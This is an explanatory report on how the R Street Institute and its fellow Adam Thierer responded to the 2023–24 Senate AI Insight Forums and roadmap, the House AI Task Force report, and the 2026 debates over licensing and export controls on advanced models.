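# R Street Institute on the Senate AI Insight Forums and the House AI Task Force Report

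## What were the Senate and House AI efforts, and who speaks for R Street?

Between June 2023 and December 2024, both chambers of the US Congress tried to develop a policy for artificial intelligence. In the Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, held nine closed-door meetings with outside experts, called the AI Insight Forums. He and three colleagues then published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024. The House of Representatives assigned the work to a bipartisan task force, which published a much longer report that December. Both documents were nonbinding advice to the congressional committees that write bills.

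The R Street Institute, a center-right think tank in Washington, commented at each step. It already held a firm view that developers should be free to release AI products first and that government should deal with harms as they appear.

### R Street and its funders

According to R Street Institute's *About R Street*, the organization was founded on 1 June 2012 by former employees of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank known for disputing climate science. Eli Lehrer, R Street's president, had run Heartland's finance and insurance program. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Eli Lehrer* (2025) reports that he left with his entire unit after Heartland ran a billboard linking climate activists to the Unabomber, the mail bomber Ted Kaczynski. The billboard prompted the split, but climate science was part of it from the start. A spokesman for the new group said it would not promote climate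 skepticism.

R Street says its mission is to support "free markets and limited, effective government". It works on technology, insurance, criminal justice, energy and elections, and sometimes joins with groups to its left, such as Friends of the Earth. It began with five employees and $700,000 in annual revenue. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that by mid-2025 R Street had about 80 staff and around $15 million in revenue, roughly half from foundations and half from corporations.

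R Street publishes less about who those donors are. It links to its Form 990s, the annual returns that American nonprofits file with the tax authority, but the public copies can omit donors' names, and R Street names no donors in its own account of its finances. Some foundations disclose their grants to R Street. The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* page lists grants for general operating support and for cybersecurity work, and the Packard Foundation's *R Street Institute* page lists $600,000 in 2024, spread over three years, for R Street's program on American self-government. None of these grants is specifically for AI policy, though general support can pay for any of R Street's work. This report has no comparable record for the corporate half, so an outsider cannot tell whether AI developers help pay for R Street's AI work. That would be worth knowing, since lighter regulation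 would save those developers money.

R Street says it accepts no government funding, to protect its independence. It did take a federally backed loan of between $1 million and $2 million in 2020 under the Paycheck Protection Program, which was meant to keep workers on payrolls during the pandemic. Lehrer defended the program as a proper use of government. In its impact report for 2025, R Street concedes that "no research organization is entirely free from outside influence" and describes its safeguards, mainly a process meant to let its scholars set their own research agenda.

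### Adam Thierer and his vocabulary

Adam Thierer, R Street's resident senior fellow for technology and innovation, almost always speaks for the institute on the Senate and House efforts. The impact report calls him its "resident AI expert". He has written about technology policy since 1991 and, according to R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer*, joined in 2022 after 12 years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. Before that he worked at the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation, among others. So his position on AI is an extension of his older position on the internet. That position is called permissionless innovation, and one of his books is titled *Permissionless Innovation*.

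Permissionless innovation is the policy of letting people launch new technology without prior approval and dealing with harms as they appear. Under this policy, a start-up could put a tutoring chatbot online without asking any agency, but would answer to a court or a consumer regulator if it cheated its customers.

Its opposite is precautionary regulation, which sets rules that a developer must satisfy before launch, to prevent harms that have not yet occurred. For example, forum participant Bonnie Castillo, the head of the union National Nurses United, wanted employers to have to show that AI tools are safe and equitable, as Miller (2023) reported in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* for the news site Tech Policy Press. Thierer objects to where such rules put the burden of proof. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, he argued that European regulators treat technology entrepreneurs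 as "guilty until proven innocent" of a theoretical future crime, and that small firms suffer most because they can least afford the cost of compliance. The argument for precaution is that some harms, such as a pandemic started with the help of an AI system, cannot be corrected afterwards the way a wrongly denied loan can.

AI licensing is the strictest form of precaution. It requires developers to get a government permit before building or releasing certain AI systems. OpenAI, for example, would need federal permission before releasing a model above a set level of capability.

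Sectoral regulation leaves AI to the agencies and laws that already cover each field. The Food and Drug Administration would judge software that reads X-rays, and the road-safety regulator would judge software that drives cars, with no AI agency above them.

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained one proposal for preemption, a provision in a 2025 budget bill to stop states, cities and counties from enforcing laws on AI.

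Sectoral regulation is about who regulates, a separate question from which level of government does, which is the subject of preemption. Someone can prefer existing agencies to a new one without favoring permissionless innovation, because a sectoral regulator can be as precautionary as any new agency. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, already requires approval before many medical products go on sale.

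### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Five weeks before Schumer launched the Senate effort, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI. Thierer compares everything Congress did afterwards with that hearing, because licensing and a new federal agency were both under consideration there.

Three witnesses testified: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness which rules they would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also proposed safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and audits by independent experts. Marcus asked for a safety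 review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's, and for an agency that could recall products.

So the core of Thierer's account is accurate. The head of the best-known AI company asked Congress to license his industry, and several senators liked the idea. Support continued into September 2023, when the subcommittee's chairman, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a legislative framework with a licensing regime and an independent oversight body.

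Support for licensing was mixed, though. Montgomery argued for regulating particular uses of AI according to their risk, and when Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pressed her on whether a new agency was needed, she said she did not think so. Hawley himself worried that agencies tend to fall under the control of the industries they oversee, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Free-market critics of licensing make a similar argument. Altman wanted the threshold for a license set high enough to spare small companies and open-source developers. His license would still have been a permit requirement of the kind Thierer opposes, but only for a few very large developers.

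### The Senate forums and roadmap

Schumer announced the forums on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He chose this format because he thought committee hearings alone could not keep up with the technology. Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich hosted the forums with him, and the four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. After summer briefings for senators, one of which was classified, they held nine forums that autumn. The participant numbers below come from the lists in the appendix to their roadmap.

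| Date in 2023 | Topic | Participants listed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural forum | 31 |
| 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI | 21 |
| 1 November | AI and the workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High impact uses of AI | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
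| 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 |

The working group puts the total at "more than 150 experts". Its lists have 174 entries but name 169 people, because five attended twice.

The senators moderated the forums, which were closed to the public and press. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, where they heard Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman but could not ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". However, many participants submitted written statements for publication, and others talked to reporters afterwards. Much of what outsiders know about the discussions comes from those interviews, which Miller collected forum by forum.

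Her tracker also shows how the guest list changed. Around 60 percent of those at the first forum were well-known figures from large technology companies. Across the first six forums, 44 of 108 attendees came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (which she counts as including labor unions) and 14 from universities. Later sessions were smaller and shorter. At the fourth, 16 people shared two hours. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face answered "EVERYTHING" when asked which further topics she would have liked to discuss there.

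At the first forum, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every participant raised a hand. The senators learned little from this, because a participant could have had in mind a new licensing agency or just the enforcement of existing fraud law. Differences emerged at the eighth forum, when Schumer asked each guest for a "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Several said zero. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who takes the danger seriously, told Miller that those answers coincided "almost perfectly" with a financial interest in AI. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a pro-innovation think tank, put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical and unproven dangers, such as physicists making a black hole with a particle accelerator.

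Nobody from R Street appears on the working group's lists or on Miller's. The forums did not exclude free-market views. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation and Ari Cohn of TechFreedom all attended the forum on elections, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a fierce opponent of AI regulation, attended the one on innovation. At the elections forum, Huddleston said, as supporters of sectoral regulation often do, that existing laws did not disappear when AI arrived. Thierer judged the forums from the outside, based on statements, press accounts and the final roadmap.

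When the last forum ended, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in. Schumer had promised legislation in "months, not days, not years". On 15 May 2024, the four senators instead published the Senate roadmap, a list of subjects on which they encouraged committees to act or consider acting. R Street was relieved that the roadmap included no licensing plan but unhappy about much of the rest.

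### The House task force and its report

The House had already started its own effort in February 2024, when the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. It had 12 members from each party, so neither could approve a recommendation alone, even though Republicans held the House majority. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Both had studied computer science.

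The task force consulted business leaders, officials, technical experts and legal scholars for most of a year and published the House report on 17 December 2024. Jeffries praised it as "serious, sober and substantive" in his office's announcement, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). The report came out too late for the sitting Congress to turn it into law before its term ended in January. R Street liked most of the report and objected mainly to its handling of state AI laws.

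Published descriptions of the report differ on its length and number of recommendations. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, give its length as 273 pages, while other accounts give 253. Both figures fit the same document, which has 253 numbered pages and about 20 more of front matter. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* put the number of recommendations at 89 on the day of publication, and the law firm Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* put it at 85. Both give 66 key findings and 15 subject areas, so the two organizations probably counted the recommendations differently rather than working from different versions of the text.

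## What did R Street make of the Senate's forums and roadmap?

R Street expected little from the Senate effort. In a June 2023 essay for the institute, written in response to Schumer's speech and before the first forum met, Thierer predicted that Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law or create an AI agency in the near term. Congress had done neither when its term ended in January 2025, so he was right, though only some of his reasons were good.

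### The June 2023 essay

Schumer had presented the SAFE Innovation Framework. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability, and each heading was broad. Accountability alone included advertising, racial bias and intellectual property. Schumer warned that without government action AI would be "a total free for all".

Thierer replied that plenty of existing law already applied to AI. Federal agencies could act against fraud and recall defective products, and the agencies responsible for medicines, road safety, employment and consumer finance had begun to look at algorithms in their fields. Courts could deal with new problems under negligence and product liability law. States had consumer protection laws and some statutes aimed at algorithms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Thierer accepted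 that Congress might have to fill some gaps, but he wanted government to use its existing powers first. He also suspected that some agencies were already too strict.

This is a good answer to "a total free for all", but it does not show whether the existing powers are enough. Outside fields such as medicine, agencies use most of them after a product has hurt someone, and in 2023 no agency had to examine a general-purpose model like GPT-4 before its release. Thierer disagrees with supporters of precaution, who see this as a gap.

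Thierer also opposed mandatory explainability. An AI system is explainable if its operator can give the reasons for its outputs, such as why it rejected a loan application. Thierer thought some transparency was sensible but perfect explainability was impossible, and he argued that requiring it before launch would cause delays and heavy compliance costs. The objection is fair, but Schumer had not proposed such a requirement. He had called explainability one of the thorniest problems in the field and said he wanted experts to help solve it.

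Contrary to Schumer's description, Thierer saw the forums as closer to expert advisory committees, which Congress appoints to fill in the details of binding law, than to the multistakeholder bodies that govern much of the internet. In those bodies, companies, engineers and public-interest groups agree on mostly voluntary standards, and government at most brings them together. Thierer was right about the aim, since Schumer wanted legislation. But the forums did less than an advisory committee would, because their participants drafted nothing together and four senators wrote the roadmap.

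Thierer's most useful argument was about veto points, where a committee chair or an organized lobby can stop a bill. He argued that a bill covering all of AI gives more people a reason to block it and tempts others to attach unrelated demands. He noted that opposition from truck drivers and trial lawyers had largely stopped federal legislation on driverless cars, even though it had support in both parties and dealt with only one use of AI. A broader bill would probably meet more resistance. But the example also counts against his advice to split AI policy into small bills, because the driverless-car bill was already small.

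### The fall 2023 outlook

R Street developed that advice in its *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023), published soon after the first forum. It saw three obstacles to a major law. AI was so broad that lawmakers could not agree on a definition. A great many companies, trade associations and campaign groups wanted a say. Hearings had focused on "superintelligence" and science-fiction plots, which drew attention away from practical bills.

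R Street recommended that Congress drop the most radical proposals, above all a new AI department, arguing that the country had managed the digital revolution without a "Federal Internet Agency". Congress should then, it said, divide AI policy into parts and work first on those where existing law had gaps. R Street called licensing schemes counterproductive but said lawmakers could study them and turn to them as a last resort.

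It also listed bills that might pass, including these:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission Act | Create an expert body to consider how to regulate AI |
| AI LEAD Act | Give federal agencies chief AI officers and governance boards |
| AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act | Have NIST help develop standards for companies to certify their own systems, with limited federal enforcement |
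| CREATE AI Act | Set up a national computing resource for researchers |
| Artificial Intelligence Literacy Act | Fund AI education at all levels |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act | Keep AI from launching nuclear weapons |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Regulate the use of AI in political advertising |

R Street was judging the bills' chances, not endorsing them, and it warned that some of the proposals might raise free speech problems. Still, the list shows what it could accept, including several bills that would spend public money. Nor did R Street reject every federal rule on testing. It described the certification bill, under which the government would enforce some safety standards, as a "more risk-based approach" that relied on flexible certification.

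Congress moved slowly on these narrow bills as well as on more ambitious ones, which R Street had argued were less likely to advance. In May 2024 the Senate roadmap still included a request to pass the CREATE AI Act, and a Senate committee was only then considering the elections bill.

R Street's outlook was more accurate in warning that a Congress aiming too high could end up a "non-actor" while the executive branch and the states set AI policy. President Biden signed a long executive order on AI that October, and by the following May Thierer had counted more than 700 AI proposals in Congress and the states.

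### What the roadmap contained

R Street appears to have published no analysis devoted to the roadmap. The closest is a secondhand account from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank. Its *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* credits Thierer with observing that the senators had largely avoided a broad AI agency and mandatory licensing or auditing. The institute itself called this "a positive development", and Thierer's record leaves little doubt that he agreed.

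The observation is accurate. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group proposed neither a new agency nor a licensing requirement. Its most expensive request was for at least $32 billion a year in nondefense federal spending on AI, a figure from an earlier national security commission. It wanted existing consumer protection and civil rights law to apply to AI, and asked committees to look for gaps in those laws. It also supported a federal data privacy law and asked for bills on AI-generated child abuse material and on "social scoring", or ranking citizens by their behavior.

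Some of the recommendations, though nonbinding, would lead to firm regulation if a committee acted on them. The senators wanted an analysis of when the government should require AI models to be evaluated before release. They urged companies not to release systems that fail industry standards. In the national security chapter, they asked committees to work out when powerful AI systems should face export controls. They also asked when a system would be dangerous enough in an adversary's hands to be treated as classified, like secret nuclear data.

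### Thierer's testimony and the learning period moratorium

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the roadmap came out, Thierer (2024) testified before the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, chaired by Martin Heinrich, one of the roadmap's four authors. Neither Thierer's statement nor the essay he enclosed with it mentions the roadmap, so the comparisons that follow are inferences from the two texts. The only contrast that can be traced to Thierer himself, reported by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, is between the roadmap and earlier plans for an agency, licenses and audits.

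The senators and Thierer both wanted a review of existing federal rules that affect AI. The senators supported a report by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, on federal laws and regulations that affect AI innovation. Thierer wanted every federal agency to review its own rules to find those that burden AI too heavily and establish which concerns they already cover. Both also wanted to make it easier for skilled foreign scientists and engineers to work in the United States.

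Thierer and the Working Group differed more over requirements for particular uses of AI. The Working Group was willing to have committees impose transparency, explainability and testing requirements for high-risk uses, case by case and "if necessary". Thierer criticized a Biden official's call for government auditing of AI. How much they disagree depends on details the senators left open. Thierer supports enforcing existing law, and requiring lending software to be explainable could be a way of doing that, because American lenders must already tell applicants why they refused them credit. But a general duty to submit new models for evaluation before release would be the kind of precautionary regulation he opposes.

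No R Street objection to the $32 billion has turned up. Although R Street favors limited government, Thierer had earlier listed support for supercomputing and research among the goals Congress could realistically pursue.

The clearest difference concerns the states. The roadmap contains nothing about preempting state AI laws. In the essay enclosed with his testimony, dated 29 May 2024, Thierer asked Congress for a "learning period" moratorium that would do four things:

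- stop the creation of any general-purpose AI regulator
- rule out new licensing schemes
- block "open-ended" liability for algorithms
- preempt state and local rules that interfere with a national market in AI.

Existing law would stay in force, and policymakers could still fill gaps or require transparency. Thierer expected this approach to give small companies and open-source developers room to grow, and to let lawmakers find out which problems were real before writing rules for them. He conceded that preemption would be difficult because AI touches nearly every field, and he would have left education, insurance and law enforcement to the states. If a national framework proved impossible, he wanted states to agree on similar light rules.

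Thierer's precedents show some of the difficulties. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 told the federal communications regulator to hold back from regulating in certain cases, and by his own account the regulator mostly ignored it. He thought the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 had worked better, but that law only blocked a few kinds of tax, which is much simpler than deciding which state laws on hiring or medicine count as AI regulation. Congress also made it permanent in 2016. Thierer's essay set no end date for the AI moratorium, so it is unclear when the learning period would end. A pause on state laws would also make it harder to learn by watching how different rules work in practice.

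The proposal was also a change of emphasis. In June 2023 Thierer had counted state laws, including statutes aimed at algorithms, among the reasons AI was already well governed. A year later he wanted Congress to override many of the new ones. The obvious explanation is that Colorado had just enacted the first comprehensive state AI law and California was considering strict rules for the most advanced models. Thierer (2025) took the idea to a House working group the next April in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, and it became the center of R Street's later campaign for preemption.

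### Critics who wanted more regulation

Most public criticism of the roadmap came from the opposite direction. In *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the senators said much about AI's potential and very little about the harm it was already doing. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected many similar reactions in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union gave the example of tenant-screening software that attaches other people's criminal or eviction records to applicants with similar names. Venzke noted that the senators merely acknowledged that "some have concerns" about this sort of discrimination.

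That criticism is mostly fair. The roadmap includes proposals to protect people, for example on privacy and child safety, so it is more than a spending plan. But it gives a figure for its spending request, while on bias it only asks committees to explore how AI may affect different groups.

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who direct the research group AI Now, went further and called the forums a "stalling tactic". They wanted to require companies to show that their products are safe before releasing them, the burden of proof Thierer objects to. They also feared that the $32 billion would strengthen the companies that already own most of the infrastructure.

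Some reactions to the roadmap were warmer. IBM's chief executive praised it, and Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, where Thierer used to work, found many positives in it. *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* (2024), in the libertarian magazine Reason, was less enthusiastic. It carried the subheading "It could have been a lot worse" and described the roadmap as a wish list with little content. EPIC and Reason want opposite things from Congress, but they agreed that the senators had decided very little.

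### Licensing returns in 2026

The idea of licensing AI models returned two years later, this time from the executive branch. After Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with exceptional cybersecurity abilities, in April 2026, White House National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett suggested approving advanced models much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The administration backed away from that idea. On 2 June President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before release. The order included a clause stating that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

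Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, requiring a license to distribute its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

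Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the outcome as a "de facto" licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also argued that the steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single one created it. The export controls alone are weak evidence for this, since they applied to one company for 18 days. OpenAI's conduct is better evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) noted that OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a few American companies at the government's request, although the framework was supposed to be voluntary. When Conner wrote in October, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not check which models it covered.

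Others judged the June order itself differently. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took it as a sign that opponents of regulation still prevailed in the White House. An essay in Just Security, a national security law journal, said the order's main flaw was that the review was voluntary.

Months before Conner wrote, Thierer had sided with those who saw compulsion. He called the government's vetting of models "not voluntary at all" in remarks to Politico, which R Street Institute reproduced in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He worried that an administration could use such powers against companies it disliked.

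He set out the argument at more length with Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another group that favors light regulation. Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, argued that the export controls were worse than formal licensing. A company dealing with the FDA at least knows it needs approval, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product already in use over concerns the government had not publicly explained. They expected other developers to delay new models as a result. They accused Anthropic of stirring up panic about its own technology and suspected it would use the episode to press for a formal licensing system. Anthropic had just called for governments to have the power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

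Thierer had singled out the Senate roadmap's lack of a licensing plan, but the roadmap also asked committees to decide when export controls on powerful AI systems would be justified. Congress never settled that question, and the Commerce Department acted without a standard written for the purpose.

Chilson and Thierer drew a similar lesson and asked Congress for a law on the safety of the most advanced models, with clear standards, open procedures and civilian control. In 2023, R Street had complained that fears about superintelligence were distracting Congress from practical bills. By 2026, Thierer, its leading voice on AI, wanted legislation on the most powerful systems, if only to restrain the executive branch. He and Chilson did not specify what tests a model would have to pass or whether the government could block the release of one that failed. If it could, the law would come close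 to the licensing Thierer has opposed since 2023. He still opposes broader controls. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which he wrote with his colleague Nicholas Thielman in September, attacks a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

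## What did R Street welcome in the House task force report?

Thierer approved of the House task force from the start and liked most of what it produced. When House leaders announced it in February 2024, he called it a sensible step and its two chairs a "wise choice" in press remarks that appear in R Street Institute's *Wider House Foray Into AI Policymaking Prompts Praise, Doubt*. He added that a smart task force would tell Congress to break AI policy into smaller parts and begin where existing law had gaps. R Street had asked for the same thing in its fall 2023 outlook. The task force came close to doing this. Its report has 15 chapters on subjects from data privacy to farming and does not propose one comprehensive AI law.

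Thierer gave his reaction on a podcast for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, about a day after the report came out. The transcript in Frazier, Thierer and Patja (2024), *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI’s Report*, is machine-made and may contain small errors. Thierer reviewed the report as someone who had been involved in the task force's work. R Street had no seat at the Senate forums, but he testified at one of the task force's closed sessions, and he recalled that members often stayed for several hours to listen and debate. He also admired the Republican chair, Obernolte, a former video game entrepreneur with a degree in AI who shares much of Thierer's outlook.

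### The incremental approach

Thierer mainly praised the report's general approach. He counted more than 20 uses of "flexible" or "flexibility", along with several of "agile" and "incremental", and called this a "return to normalcy" after the Senate hearing of May 2023. He thought the calmer tone mattered in itself, because entrepreneurs and investors take signals from how lawmakers talk. Obernolte had said beforehand that the United States would not try to finish the job with one 3,000-page AI bill, which is how he described the European Union's law.

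The task force wanted existing agencies to oversee AI in their own fields and recommended that they get the expertise and resources to do so. This choice of regulators is better evidence than a word count, since a licensing agency could also call itself flexible. According to Kudrin and colleagues, the task force called its report "only the first step".

Thierer described the approach accurately, since people who disliked it described it in much the same way. They disagreed with him about whether it was any good. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected 15 responses, including one from Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. Fazlullah called the approach "ex-post, sector-based", meaning that regulators act after harm occurs, one field at a time. She thought this would leave preventable harms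 in place, as she believes it did with social media.

### The comparison with Europe

Thierer's case for the approach depends heavily on a comparison between the United States and Europe, which he called the focus of his life's work. He treats the two as a natural experiment because they are similar places that adopted different policies. In the 1990s the Clinton administration and a Republican Congress mostly let internet companies launch products without prior approval. The European Union issued data protection directives and later added broader laws on privacy, online platforms and AI.

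By Thierer's figures, 19 of the 25 largest digital technology companies by market value are American and only one is European. Of the 100 largest digital employers, 48 are American. When he asks audiences to name a leading digital company from the European Union, the best answer he usually gets is Spotify. He concluded that the American policy worked for free speech as well as for business.

The gap is real, but these figures cannot show how much of it regulation caused, because the United States and Europe started from different positions. The United States already had Microsoft, Intel and Apple, a large venture capital industry and a huge market with one main language. European start-ups had to expand across many languages and national legal systems.

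The timing is also a problem. The EU's general privacy regulation took effect in 2018, and its main platform laws and AI Act came later. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant by then, so those laws cannot explain why Europe failed to produce rivals to them in the 2000s. The earlier data directives might explain some of that failure, but Thierer would need to separate their effect from that of all the other differences.

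By his own count, five of the top 25 companies are outside both regions. Tencent and Alibaba grew in China under a government that tightly controls online speech, so light regulation is evidently not the only route to large technology companies. Counting large companies also leaves out any privacy Europeans may have gained. A stronger test would follow similar companies before and after a particular rule took effect.

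Thierer may still be right about compliance costs. The task force also found that federal compliance requirements were likely to fall hardest on small businesses, and it recommended easing them. This finding is good evidence for simpler rules, but it does not show that Europe's rules caused its shortage of giant technology companies.

### Which problems need new law?

Thierer was especially pleased that the task force asked whether AI had created a new problem or changed an old one. His example of a new problem was intimate deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images of people made without their consent. He accepted that AI had made possible a harm older laws did not cover, and that lawmakers would probably need to pass new ones.

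He used driverless cars as an example of an old problem, because governments have regulated cars for a century even though the computer is new. Likewise, the FDA has dealt with computerized medicine for 15 to 20 years, so Congress does not need to start from nothing when a medical device includes AI. As in June 2023, he wanted lawmakers to use the existing rules first.

The task force's wording supports this reading but is more open to new regulation than Thierer's summary suggests. The task force accepted that some risks were "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist". It wanted lawmakers to consider more thoroughly how well existing regulation worked for issues that had emerged recently. The Center for AI Policy, which argued for robust safety measures, quoted both passages with approval.

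The test is a sensible starting point, but it can't be used to decide every case. Discrimination in hiring is an old problem and already illegal, but an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her may be unable to use the law. The task force partly recognized this when it recommended that AI systems be transparent to the people they affect. General-purpose models are an even harder case, because the same model can write advertisements, give medical advice and help a hacker, and no single sector's regulator is responsible for all of these uses.

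Thierer connected the test to the principle he considers most important in AI regulation, that the law should focus on what AI systems do rather than how they work inside. Under that principle, a regulator would punish a lender whose software discriminated against Black applicants but would not tell the lender how to build the software. Thierer took the principle from Obernolte's articles and speeches and said it had "very much informed" the report.

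The task force followed this principle only in part. On synthetic images, video and audio, it wanted policymakers to concentrate on demonstrable harms rather than speculative ones, which fits the principle. But its civil rights recommendations included keeping humans involved in significant decisions and having developers write standards to reduce bias. It also wanted agencies to disclose information about the data, software and model development behind the government's own systems. Thierer's account leaves out these measures, which concern how people build and run AI and apply before anyone has shown that a particular system caused harm.

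### Open models

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Start-ups can build on such a model without paying its developer for access, but the developer cannot withdraw the model if criminals start using it.

Thierer quoted the task force's finding that "there is currently limited evidence that open models should be restricted" and said he was "extraordinarily pleased". He read the report as freely allowing open models and even encouraging them. That reading is a little generous, because although the task force found that open models encourage innovation and competition, it also listed dangers, including help for foreign adversaries and AI-generated child abuse material. It wanted further study of whether the models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons,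 and it did not rule out later restrictions.

Thierer also praised the Biden administration's work on open models, though he seldom praised it on AI. A Commerce Department agency had examined the "marginal risk" of open models, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. He expected more disagreement among conservatives, some of whom saw open models as a security threat while others saw them as competition for the largest technology companies.

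### Energy, health care and farming

Thierer expected energy to be one of the first subjects Congress and the Trump administration would act on in 2025. The task force had linked AI to national security and called a robust power grid "a necessity". It estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 used about as much electricity as 4,800 homes use in a year. It also thought AI could help run the grid and advance nuclear power. Thierer hoped for a nuclear revival and saw a chance for bipartisan agreement, although he expected some Democrats to ask about the climate effects.

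On 14 January 2025, less than a month after the interview, the outgoing Democratic president, Joe Biden, signed an order to speed up the building of American data centers and the clean energy to run them. So Thierer was right that the subject had support in both parties. Kate Brennan, associate director of AI Now, saw this agreement as a danger. She objected that AI was expanding in energy and defense with few legislative hurdles, and that fast-tracked data centers might be allowed to exceed pollution limits.

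On health care, Thierer pointed to the task force's finding that AI could reduce administrative work and speed up drug development and diagnosis. He thought lawmakers might try pilot programs in Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs for older and poorer Americans. The task force recommended support for research, incentives to adopt AI, and protections for privacy and safety. It also warned that inconsistent medical data made adoption harder.

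Thierer was less sure what Congress would do about farming. The task force expected gains from precision agriculture, in which farmers use sensors and software to make decisions such as how much water each part of a field needs. Thierer has relatives in Illinois who already sit back while computerized tractors plow their fields, and he guessed that Congress might just encourage more of this or spend money on it. The task force found that cost and poor internet connections were holding farmers back. Claire Kelloway of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thought the task force had missed a bigger problem. She argued that large agricultural companies control much of the data and can profit by having their software recommend their own products.

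### Thierer's milder reservations

Apart from state law, Thierer had three mild complaints. The first was that the report contained a good deal of "ambiguous language and aspirational statements". He said the task force avoided the difficult question altogether in some chapters. For example, it held back from recommending new copyright legislation on AI training while many lawsuits were pending over the use of books, news and art for that purpose.

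Thierer also noticed some industrial policy, the use of public money to build up chosen industries. The task force wanted continued federal support for AI research, which had received $2.9 billion in 2023. He joked that spending was a "love fest" because every member of Congress likes to bring money home, but he did not say which spending he would cut. That fits his earlier acceptance of public money for research.

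Thierer's third complaint was that the task force had said little about export controls or limits on computing power, and that it was unclear where its members stood on AI safety. This complaint turned out to matter most, given the Commerce Department's later export controls on Anthropic. Other readers' reactions support his point about AI safety. Neil Chilson, later his co-author, praised the task force for rejecting "AI doom" scenarios, while the Center for AI Policy praised it for acknowledging new risks.

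### Harms and remedies

Civil rights groups and AI critics welcomed the task force's account of discrimination but wanted more done about it. Brennan said the task force had mentioned many harms but offered "few meaningful policy recommendations." She also thought it favored adopting AI even in fields where the benefits were unproven. Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, was pleased that the task force had recognized the danger to civil rights but said legislation must follow immediately. His colleague Alex Ault warned Congress against writing "blank checks" for AI development while Black people and other communities of color suffered the consequences.

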